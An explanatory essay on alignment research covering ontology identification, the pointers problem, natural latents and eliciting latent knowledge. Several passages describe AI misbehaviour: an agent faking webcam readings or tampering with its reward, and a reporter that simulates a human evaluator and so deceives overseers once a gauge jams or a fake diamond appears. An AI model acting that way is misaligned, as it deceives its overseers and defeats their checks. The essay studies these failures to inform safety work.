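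Letting the agent consider nuclear physics doesn't help if the function still looks for 6s. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.999999 to a nuclear world and one in a million to an atomic world. In the nuclear world, the function finds no 6s and returns 0 whatever happens.

- Plan A makes a billion diamonds if the world is nuclear and one if it is atomic. Its expected score is 0.000001.
- Plan B makes none if the world is nuclear and two if it is atomic. Its expected score is 0.000002.

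The agent chooses plan B, even though it is almost certain that this plan will produce nothing.

The goal was precise only relative to a list of things that exist. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, so it covers carbon-14, which has two more than ordinary carbon. A programmer in 1900 could not have decided whether to include carbon-14, and nobody today can decide how the goal applies to whatever might lie beneath quarks, the particles that make up protons. The decision may also depend on values. Arbital compares carbon-14 to a chimpanzee encountered by people who had previously met only humans and things like rocks. These people could learn all about the chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide whether to care about it as they do about a person.

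According to Arbital, the problem will probably arise long before an AI discovers new physics. An agent that learns its own model may find a more efficient way to represent the same diamonds, and the variable its programmers identified as "carbon" may then disappear or stand for something else.

### Why not define the goal by the sensor readings?

An agent's possible sensor readings stay the same no matter how its model changes, so a goal defined in terms of them, such as "make the webcam show diamonds", never needs translating. AIXI's goal, a high value on its reward channel, is of this kind.

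The goal is then about the readings, which the agent can fake. Arbital points out that AIXI could satisfy the webcam goal by building a machine that takes over the webcam and feeds it pictures of diamonds. De Blanc rejects goals of this type because people build agents for their effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. The specification is stable and well defined, but its YES-region contains every outcome in which something other than diamonds produces the right readings, like the jammed gauge on the empty tank. Adding a scale and a microscope would exclude some fakes, but an agent that controls all the instruments can fake all their readings.

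A better design is to have the agent score each plan by what its model predicts will happen in the world. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, describes this as solving the easy half of the problem of agents tampering with their own reward. A plan to hijack the webcam gets a low score because the model predicts pictures but no diamonds. But the agent can only calculate that score if its objective identifies which parts of the model represent diamonds, which is the original problem.

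### De Blanc's translation procedure

De Blanc offers a method for models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent also has a *utility function* U, which assigns a number to every state of the old model. To carry U over to the new model:

1. Choose a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over the old states.
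2. Choose a second map ψ that does the same in the other direction. (De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, although it needn't be a true inverse.)
3. Measure how badly each model imitates the other when the maps translate between them, and search for the pair of maps that makes this as small as possible.
4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities.

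The quantity in step 3 is

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the old and new models' transition probabilities for action x, and A₀ and A₁ are their sensor probabilities. The expression ψT₀ˣφ, read from right to left, describes a detour: translate a new state into the old model, take action x there, and translate the result back. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the detour's predictions are from the model's own. For one starting state it is the sum of p log(p/q) over the possible results, where p is the model's own probability and q is the detour's. It is 0 if they match, and D adds it up over all the starting states. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes inconsistent. The version above follows his description in words.)

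Suppose the hospital robot starts with a model of two states, dock and storeroom, which are worth 10 and 5 to the nurses. The robot can stay where it is or move to the other place, and a light comes on whenever the robot is in the dock. The robot then learns that the dock has no power 10% of the time, independently from one minute to the next, so its new model has three states.

| New state | Old state under φ | Translated utility |
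|---|---|---|
| Dock with power | Dock | 10 |
| Dock without power | Dock | 10 |
| Storeroom | Storeroom | 5 |

The map ψ sends the old "dock" to the powered dock with probability 0.9 and the unpowered one with probability 0.1. For example, if the robot stays in an unpowered dock, the new model predicts that the dock will have power in the next minute with probability 0.9. The detour through the old model maps "dock without power" to "dock", applies the "stay" action, which leaves the state unchanged, and maps "dock" back to the powered and unpowered docks with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The two predictions match, so the divergence is 0. Every other term is also 0, and no other pair of maps achieves this.

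If φ instead treated the unpowered dock as half dock and half storeroom, the detour would give the three new states probabilities of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5. The divergence for this case alone would be

0.9 log(0.9/0.45) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.05) = log 2 ≈ 0.69,

and the whole quantity would come to about 2.18.

So the procedure gives a clear answer, but a robot in a dead dock still earns the full 10 points. No way of matching the two models can recover a preference that the programmer never wrote down.

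De Blanc tested his method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and discovers that there are five. The agent can move left or right, can see when it is at either end, and wants to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc's program improved randomly chosen maps in small steps and reached several stopping points. The best of ten runs matched each end with the same end and split the middle place about equally between the two old inner places. Only the right-hand end had a utility of 1, as most people would expect. This was an easy test because the agent's sensors alone identify the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and not computationally tractable for large models.

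If no sensor distinguishes the dock from the storeroom, the answer can be arbitrary. Without the dock light in either of the robot's models, every state gives the same reading. The two old states then look and behave alike, since staying keeps the robot in either one and moving takes it to the other. If φ sends both dock states to "storeroom" and the storeroom to "dock", and ψ is changed to match, every term is still 0, but the storeroom is now worth 10 and the dock 5. Whether the robot parks in the dock or the storeroom depends on where the search for maps started.

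De Blanc required the maps to depend only on the structure of the models and not on the names of their states. That is sensible, but here the structure is the same after a swap. Putnam's sentences about the two tanks likewise all stayed true when he exchanged what the words stood for. If the robot knew it was in the dock when it changed models, it could break the tie, because whichever new state it was in would have to be a dock state, but De Blanc's quantity doesn't use that information.

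### The pointers problem

An AI and the person it works for may have different ontologies from the start, even if neither ontology ever changes. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that people's values depend on *latent variables*, quantities in their models of the world that they infer rather than observe directly. For example, people want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy, and they may also care about strangers they will never meet. The problem is to specify what those variables correspond to in the world, or in an AI's model of it.

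Asking people to compare outcomes doesn't solve this. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice the killings in worlds where the pictures include no such reports. The AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

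Watching what people do also cannot always reveal what they value. Suppose someone's utility is *a* + *wh*, where *a* depends on their choices and *h* is the happiness of a stranger whom none of those choices affect. The term *wh* is the same for every choice, so the person acts identically whether *w* is 0 or 1,000. An AI that learned *w* = 0 would predict all of this person's behaviour correctly. But the AI can affect the stranger, and might sacrifice them for a trivial gain in *a*.

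Some latent variables in a person's model have no counterpart in the AI's. Wentworth imagines a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI adopts this person's model, it will predict the world badly. If it uses its own model, it has no variable for how happy the ghosts are.

Demski uses a harder case to answer the objection that if there are no ghosts, there is nothing to do about them. In this case, people explain nearly all their morality, including honesty and not murdering relatives, as a way to please their ancestors' ghosts. When they learn that ghosts don't exist, they could keep those values without the explanation, drop every value that depended on it, or keep some and drop others. They might not trust their own first reaction. An AI that picked one of these options for them would be making a moral decision, although its designers might describe it as a translation.

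Demski's other example is depression. Many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other, although people talk about it as if it were a single hidden condition. An AI with a detailed model of the symptoms might have no variable for depression itself. Its better model should make it more useful to someone who wants to be rid of depression, but the AI could also fail by merely convincing people that they had been cured.

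These cases differ enough that a single solution may not exist. In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that ontology identification is a family of problems. Sometimes the new model is only more detailed, as when physicists found that atoms have parts. Sometimes the context changes, as when pointing a finger is harmless in one culture but an insult in another. Sometimes the goal concerns something that doesn't exist, like finding the sister of someone who has no sister.

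### Learning the concept from examples

A commenter on Arbital's article about the diamond maximiser argues that the example creates its own difficulty. It tempts people to write a model of the world by hand and define diamond within it, which the commenter says everyone agrees is a dead end. If an agent instead learned from experience what a "programmer" is, the commenter argues, the same learning process could find the programmers again under a new theory of physics. The commenter still accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

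This is a good objection to treating the agent with the 6s as a forecast. Current AI systems learn their concepts from large amounts of text and images, not from a list of atoms. People's concepts also survive big changes in their understanding of physics. Someone who learns that a table is mostly empty space can still recognize one. Arbital itself suggests that an agent could keep "diamond" as a high-level concept and reattach it to new parts as its physics improved, though it adds that nobody had worked out the mathematics.

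But examples only settle the cases they cover. If an agent learns "diamond" from a thousand diamonds and a thousand pieces of glass, "diamond" and "sparkling stone harder than glass" fit the examples equally well. The same was true of "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" in CoinRun. If the agent's model changes and it relearns the concept from the same stones, both concepts still fit. A third concept, "whatever the person labelling the stones would call a diamond", fits the labels even better if the person made mistakes.

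Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, describes how fairly simple training might produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. He doesn't require the AI to *maximise* diamonds, so his target is easier than Yudkowsky's. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a critic objects that even an AI with a "diamond-ish" goal could turn out badly unless its designers were very careful. Turner replies there that reinforcement learning can recombine skills learned by imitation and so outperform human experts. This explains how the AI could become capable, but not what "diamond" would refer to after the AI had changed its model of the world.

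A modest version of the problem arises in recent robotics research. According to *GIFT* (2026), a reward function learned from demonstrations "may assign arbitrary or misleading values to novel states" that the training data did not cover. The paper proposes basing the reward on the person's high-level intent instead of on patterns specific to the training setting. That should help when the intent is clear and the surroundings are new. But the hospital robot could not use this method to determine whether a dead dock counts if the nurses had never considered the question.

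The evidence about which concepts survive a change of model is also thin. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes one leading line of research for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and very rarely considering concepts like friendship or loyalty. The post proposes a broader list, from oranges and a particular ball to monogamy and consciousness. A reader suggested adding honesty, and asked whether a person who sets an ant trap is being dishonest to the ants. If not, perhaps honesty applies only between agents who communicate as rough equals, and it is unclear whether a far more intelligent AI would apply it to people.

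### Asking when a concept splits

The hospital robot could ask the nurses whether a dock without power counts. Arbital recommends this approach, especially when different readings of the goal would lead to different plans. Suppose the nurses say that a dead dock is worth 0. If the power is out 10% of the time, heading for the dock is worth 9 on average, which is still more than the storeroom's 5, so the robot should go there either way. If the power were out 60% of the time, the dock would be worth only 4 and the robot should go to the storeroom.

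In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns a task from a person's demonstrations and measures how much each feature of the task varies across them. It compares this variation with that in simulated behaviour that either pursues the feature or ignores it. Where the demonstrations give only weak evidence about whether a feature matters, the robot asks the person about it and collects new demonstrations. This can distinguish a person who doesn't care about a feature from one who never had occasion to show that they do. However, the method starts from a list of features, so a robot could not ask about power if power were not on its list.

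*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains language models to ask for clarification. A model is rewarded for the right final answer and for asking questions that yield useful information. It also gets a bonus for asking when a request is ambiguous, but none for staying silent when the request is clear. Each request in the training data needs a label saying whether it is ambiguous. People can label ordinary questions this way, but nobody could have labeled in advance an ambiguity that only appears after a discovery, like the one about carbon-14.

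Arbital points out that the instruction "ask the programmers" also refers to things in the world. If the agent's objective describes programmers as being made of carbon atoms, a change in its model of physics could leave it unable to find anyone to ask. This seems unlikely in a system that learned about people from examples, but it is still a reason to define the people an agent should consult in a way that doesn't depend on the part of the model being revised.

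### When no translation is correct

De Blanc's procedure always returns the best pair of maps its search has tried, but if the old term was "ghost", for example, even the best available map could be a bad one. Demski would prefer an agent that fails gracefully when no good translation exists to one that adopts the least bad translation.

If even the best maps leave a large mismatch by de Blanc's measure, that could serve as a warning, and the agent should stop and report it. A small mismatch isn't enough reason to go ahead, since both of the robot's translations without the dock light scored a perfect 0. The agent should also check whether all the maps that score about equally well rank its plans in the same order. The dead dock case passes both tests, but the robot still needs to ask the nurses, because the gap was in the objective and not in the translation.

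*Natural Latents* (2025) instead looks for conditions that guarantee a translation. Demski doubts that translation is always the right aim. He suggests that an AI should use whichever model people would trust to track the things they care about, as a patient might trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge depression better than the patient can. On this view, people need good grounds to expect the AI's estimate to follow the truth. If they only required it to agree with their own estimate, the AI could meet the requirement by fooling them. Good grounds for trust are harder to find when nobody can observe the outcome, the situation that *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) addresses.

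## When is a concept in one model guaranteed a counterpart in another?

A concept in one model is guaranteed a counterpart in another if each of two separate observations is enough to determine the concept, both models make the same predictions about those observations, and the other model fully explains how the observations are related. Wentworth and David Lorell prove this in *Natural Latents*. De Blanc searched for a translation between two particular models, whereas this result applies to any model that meets the conditions, including models nobody has built yet.

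### Two models of one coin

Two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have completely different internal variables. *Natural Latents* starts from this old philosophical problem of *indeterminacy*, and credits the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who wrote about it in 1975, with popularising it.

Suppose Alice and Bob both predict the flips of a coin. In Alice's model, the coin has a fixed bias, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Bob's model contains an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". For each flip, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same kind. Bob's model has no variable for the coin's bias.

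The two models agree on the probability of every sequence of flips. For two heads in a row, Alice averages *p*² over all possible biases and gets 1/3, while Bob multiplies 1/2 by 2/3 and also gets 1/3. No number of flips could show which model is right. But Alice's variable never changes, while Bob's changes with every flip, so it isn't obvious what an instruction about the coin's bias would refer to in Bob's model.

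*Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that a neural network's concepts can probably be translated faithfully into ours, though they could in principle be too different. People do share concepts in practice. Babies learn a new word from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it.

### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob must give the same probability to every combination of values of the two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model also has a latent variable, Λ, which may satisfy either of two conditions.

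- **Mediation.** Once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** You can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty.

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated regions. You can measure the temperature very precisely from either region alone, so temperature is redundant. Once you know the temperature, learning the state of one region gives you almost no further information about the other, so temperature also mediates.

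Other variables satisfy only one condition, or neither. The temperature rounded to the nearest hundred degrees is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because a precise reading in one region would still improve your prediction for the other. A list of every molecule's position and speed mediates, but nobody could work it out from one region. The speed of a single molecule satisfies neither condition.

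### Why a mediating variable determines a redundant one

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another variable Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. The argument is short:

1. Fix the value of Λ. By mediation, X₁ now carries no information about X₂.
2. Suppose that Λ′ could still take two different values. X₁ would show which one it was, because Λ′ is redundant.
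3. X₂ also determines Λ′, so knowing Λ′ would rule out some values of X₂. X₁ would then carry information about X₂ after all, which contradicts the first step.

So Λ′ has only one possible value once Λ is known. If the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

The first term on the right is the mediation error, the number of bits of information X₁ still provides about X₂ when you know Λ. The other two are redundancy errors. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a compact algebraic proof along these lines.

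The second theorem applies when all Alice knows about Bob's latent variable is that it mediates. If her variable also mediates, it is guaranteed to be a function of his, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" part follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable. X₁ mediates trivially, because knowing X₁ leaves no uncertainty about it. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ as well, which means it satisfies the redundancy condition.

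The assumption that Alice's variable mediates is necessary, as a commenter on *Natural Latents* pointed out. A variable that is always "yes" is a function of everything, so it translates perfectly into any model, but it is useless.

The AI can meet one of the two conditions and its overseer the other. If the overseer's concept is redundant and the AI's variables mediate, the AI's variables determine the overseer's concept, even if that concept doesn't explain everything the observations have in common. But the theorem doesn't identify the function that translates the AI's variables into the overseer's concept, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that finding which concepts match is still hard work.

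### Two batches of 1,000 flips

To show how the errors behave, *Natural Latents* has a third person, Carol, flip a coin 1,000 times and record whether heads or tails came up more often. (The paper uses the median, which is equivalent.) She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. As in Alice's model, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start.

The flips are independent once you know the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the batches. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant because the first batch determines it exactly and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it.

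A rough calculation gives almost the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. The majority is in serious doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%. In that case the uncertainty is about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits. The two batches have different majorities less than 2% of the time.

Wentworth and Lorell use the larger redundancy error twice and conclude that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. They suggest counting the two errors separately as an exercise, which gives 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits.

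The theorem also applies to Bob, who has no concept of bias. In his model, only the urn connects the batches, so its contents after the first 1,000 flips mediate between them. Those contents also determine the majority in the first batch exactly, because the urn gained one ball for each flip. So an instruction such as "bet on whichever side came up more often" keeps its meaning when translated from Alice's model to Bob's.

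### Is "this borrower is failing" a natural latent?

The same test applies to the credit-market concept of a "failing" company. When a company is failing, its bond prices normally collapse, rating agencies downgrade it, and it misses payments. If each of these signs always appeared in failing companies and never in others, "failing" would be a natural latent. You could tell that a company was failing from any one sign, and once you knew that, you could learn nothing more about one sign from the others.

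An engineered default, like the one planned for Hovnanian, shows up only in the payments. Suppose one borrower in a hypothetical group of 1,000 has such a default.

| | Prices collapse | Prices hold |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a payment | 30 | 1 |
| Pays on time | 0 | 969 |

The 30 borrowers in the first column are failing and the rest are not. Prices still identify the failing borrowers exactly, but identifying them from payments now produces one mistake. Averaged over all borrowers, payments leave about 0.006 bits of uncertainty about whether a borrower is failing, roughly a ninth of the error in the coin example.

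Suppose that an AI's only latent variable is "has missed a payment". This variable mediates between prices and payments trivially, because it is one of them. Translating "failing" as "has missed a payment" meets the theorem's bound and is right for 999 borrowers out of 1,000, but it is wrong for the engineered default. An average error in bits gives little weight to a rare case, however much money depends on it.

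Choosing different observations helps. Suppose X₁ is the bond price and X₂ is the credit rating, and both still identify failing borrowers exactly. Then any variable that mediates between them must determine "failing" exactly. "Has missed a payment" no longer qualifies, because it doesn't fully explain why prices and ratings move together. Anyone faking a failure would also have to move the price and the rating. That is harder but not always impossible. The Hovnanian deal, for example, included new notes designed to trade far below face value.

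Real prices and ratings are also less reliable than this, because prices can fall on a rumour and ratings often change late. "Failing" is at best an approximate natural latent, and for some concepts even a good approximation may not exist.

### How noise destroys exact matches

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* shows that a little noise can break the exact conditions. Let X₁ be a fair coin flip and let X₂ be a copy of it, except that 1% of the time a fresh flip replaces the copy. The two still share 0.955 bits of information, but only a constant is exactly redundant between them. When X₁ is heads, X₂ can be either heads or tails, so a function of X₂ that always agrees with a function of X₁ must take the same value for both.

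An exact natural latent exists only if the most information that both observers can extract with certainty equals the least information needed to explain the connection between their observations. If one observation is a copy of the other that is wrong 10% of the time, the first quantity is 0 bits and the second is 0.873 bits, so no exact natural latent exists. The information the two observations share is 0.531 bits, which is between the two.

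A follow-up, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, works out how small the errors can get. It counts redundancy errors more leniently, as the information about Λ that one observation would add to the other. Whatever the probabilities, the two redundancy errors then add up to

I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

The first two terms give how much more information the concept contains than the observations share. The last term is the mediation error. A richer concept therefore explains more of the connection between the observations, but less of the concept can be inferred from either observation alone.

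For two noisy measurements that follow a joint normal distribution, a concept that mediates exactly has redundancy errors that approach half a bit each as the measurements become almost identical. The errors drop to zero only when the measurements match perfectly. The same happens with the coin's bias, because however many flips Alice has seen, a second batch of the same length halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her another half a bit of information. *Natural Latents* uses the bias of a die as an example of an approximate natural latent. That seems fair for long batches, since half a bit is small compared with the roughly 4.4 bits that 1,000 coin flips provide about the bias, but more flips won't remove that half-bit error.

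It is still unknown whether every natural latent in this lenient sense has a nearly equivalent latent that each observation almost determines. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved this, but later found a fatal flaw in the proof. The follow-up settles the question only for normal distributions.

### When predictions agree only approximately

The theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not always small differences between Alice's and Bob's predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample. A million bits go into a cable and a million come out. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost sure that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

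Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because his model contains almost nothing for a latent to explain. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

A commenter objected that Alice and Bob believe in very different worlds, and that people and AI systems trained on similar data would not differ in this way. If so, the divergence is a poor measure of how similar two models are. The objection is reasonable, but it leaves the theory without a general guarantee for models that nearly agree. The post proves a weaker guarantee for a particular way of constructing the latent variable, with a bound that gets worse as the number of observations grows.

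The gap matters for capable AI because a system that predicts better than its overseers makes different predictions from theirs. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, a co-author mentions another version of the theory that covers approximate agreement. A separate theory, *condensation*, has a similar aim. According to *Condensation and relevance*, it is meant to show that agents who agree on some objective observations, such as scientific instrument readings, will also share abstract concepts under some further assumptions.

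### A match between models is not a match with the world

Even a perfect translation only connects one model to another. If Alice and Bob can each tell from either of two gauges whether a tank is full, their concepts match, but jamming both gauges would mislead them in the same way.

Many things people care about don't meet the redundancy condition. As another commenter noted, typical sensors often don't come close to determining them. Examples include the happiness of a stranger whom nobody is watching and the hospital robot's location when the dock has no light. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't guarantee them a counterpart. For an agent told to make diamonds, the material of a stone is more likely to meet the condition, since any chip would reveal it, but redundancy among chips doesn't settle whether carbon-14 should count.

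### Do trained networks converge on the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell suspect that many kinds of mind will use natural latents when they exist. A natural latent is the smallest variable that fully explains the connection between a set of observations, and also the largest that each observation determines. It should therefore suit any system with limited capacity or unreliable inputs. As evidence that concepts converge, they cite Huh and colleagues' 2024 *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as neural networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from text and others from images.

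Huh and colleagues tested this on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A network represents each item as a list of numbers, which makes it possible to measure how near two items are. For each picture, they found the ten pictures that a vision model places nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model places nearest to its caption. The score is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common. Better language models got higher scores.

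*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (May 2026) called the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but noted that researchers did not agree on what the networks were converging to. Other 2026 studies found less convergence than the hypothesis suggests.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise simply because larger networks have more layers and longer vectors. They corrected for this by shuffling the captions and measuring how much similarity appeared by chance. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour score. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances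 between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that the agreement is not limited to close neighbours. For each model, the paper found the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items, then counted how many links two models had in common. All 204 pairs of vision and language models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and better models generally shared more. The models agreed much less on exact distances. When a 1% mismatch in a distance cut a link's weight by almost two thirds, less than 6% of the original agreement remained.

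The most damaging result, about the number of items, comes from *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the nearest-neighbour test with up to 15 million pictures and captions to choose from.

| Comparison | Items to choose from | Share of ten nearest neighbours in common |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model and language model | 1,024 | 13.5% |
| Vision model and language model | 15 million | 0.8% |
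| Two vision models, or two language models | 1 million to 15 million | 35–62% |

In a small collection, both models may pick the same neighbour because there is no closer item. With millions of items, the vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues fixed the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. The models therefore share broad categories but organise the details differently. This also weakens the two earlier findings, because both studies used a collection of only 1,024 items, where ten neighbours is already about 1%.

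More capable language models and longer captions did not close the gap. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, recent models no longer followed the trend Huh and colleagues had found, although the trend partly continued on two older language benchmarks. Longer captions helped only up to about 100–250 words.

These results are roughly what the theory of natural latents predicts. If a picture is X₁ and its caption is X₂, either is usually enough to tell that the subject is a car, so "car" is nearly redundant. The angle of the photograph is in the picture but seldom in the caption, so a language model is not guaranteed to represent it. The fit is only suggestive, however, because the experiments compare whole representations and do not test whether one model's variable is a function of another's. A coauthor of *Natural Latents* also warned that anyone applying the theory directly to language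 models was probably "very deeply confused".

Similar behaviour is not strong evidence of similar concepts either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies a class of models that includes common language models and image classifiers. If two of these models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their representations use all the available dimensions, a linear transformation converts one model's representations into the other's. If the probabilities are only nearly the same, the representations can be very different.

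Their proof uses two classifiers that arrange the categories differently. For example, one might place cats next to dogs, while the other places them next to trucks. As both classifiers become more confident in the right answers, their probabilities become almost identical, but their arrangements stay just as different. Nielsen and colleagues also found large differences between real image classifiers that performed about equally well. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, so greater width may help in practice, though this isn't guaranteed.

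## Can overseers tell the intended event from its appearance?

Overseers who can only grade an AI's answers have no guarantee of telling the intended event from its appearance. Researchers have had some success reading a model's beliefs from its internal workings instead, but they have mostly tested this on facts they already knew. The general problem, called *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), is to get an AI to report honestly what it knows about things the person asking can't see.

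### A diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its *predictor* takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI looks for actions whose predicted footage people like. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they have to judge those plans by the footage alone. They would approve a plan that lets a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake as readily as one that stops the thief.

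To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must take the swap into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

Two very different reporters could do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* expresses the predictor's inferences in human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions.

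| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief leaves a convincing fake | A diamond | no | yes |

People can't label the last case correctly. If they leave it out, both reporters fit the training data perfectly. If they include it and label it "yes", the human simulator fits better. The reporters therefore disagree only when a deception succeeds, much as a committee's ruling and the actual credit event differ only when the committee is wrong or never rules.

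### Better training data

In Christiano and colleagues' method, one side proposes a training strategy and the other looks for any plausible case in which it would fail. They first consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage. This person knows about the trick, so a simple human simulator would get some labels wrong. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks for every trick people could think of would get them right. That reporter would still fail if the AI used physics nobody knew.

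AI assistants might teach people that physics. However, some kinds of knowledge may take far fewer resources to acquire by training a network than by doing science, so an AI could know things that people couldn't learn with comparable resources. In a third strategy, people adopt whichever model of the world makes the best predictions. That model might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond, which brings back the problem of ontology identification.

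These counterexamples show that each strategy could fail, but not how likely it is to fail. They also include only cases in which the AI understands the question, knows the answer and gives an unambiguously wrong one.

### The impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Friedl, Ward and colleagues, restates the problem of the two reporters as a theorem. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, in which circles stand for facts about the world, squares for an agent's decisions and diamonds for its reward. Arrows show what influences what, and the arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when it decides.

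The paper's main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but nobody records it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. The theorem relies on the following definitions:

- A variable is *observable* to someone who has direct access to it when making a decision, and *latent* otherwise.
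- An answer is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. It may still be false. A football referee who trusts linesmen with 99% accuracy is being honest even when they mislead him.
- An agent is *robustly capable* if it acts optimally under every change in the probabilities, such as a move to a hotter country or an instrument that jams. It can also be robustly capable on a limited set of such changes, such as those used in training.
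- A training strategy is *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either.

Suppose an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, and it makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions. According to the theorem, if a training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest agent.

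Here is how that could happen to the weather reporter, with invented numbers. The sun shines on 40% of days. The rain gauge reads "dry" on 90% of sunny days and 15% of other days, so a dry reading means an 80% chance of sunshine. The developers train the agent while the gauge works. Later the gauge jams at "dry". The agent knows this, but the evaluator doesn't.

| Gauge | Reading | Agent's probability of sunshine | Honest answer | Evaluator's answer |
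|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Dry | 80% | Sunny | Sunny |
| Working | Rain | 7% | Not sunny | Not sunny |
| Jammed | Dry | 40% | Not sunny | Sunny |

The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. While the gauge works, both goals lead to the same answers. An agent that always pursues the second goal therefore performs perfectly in training, and an indifferent strategy may produce it. Once the gauge jams, this agent says "sunny" every day and is right 40% of the time, although it could be right 60% of the time by saying "not sunny".

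In the proof, an evaluator makes no mistakes if its best guess always matches the best guess from the agent's evidence. The evaluator here meets that condition in training, even though it is wrong about the weather on one dry day in five.

A companion theorem covers evaluator mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. If the training data include days with a jammed gauge and the evaluator still rewards "sunny", an honest agent loses reward on those days. Every robustly capable agent is then certain to be dishonest, rather than only at risk of it.

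### What the theorem leaves open

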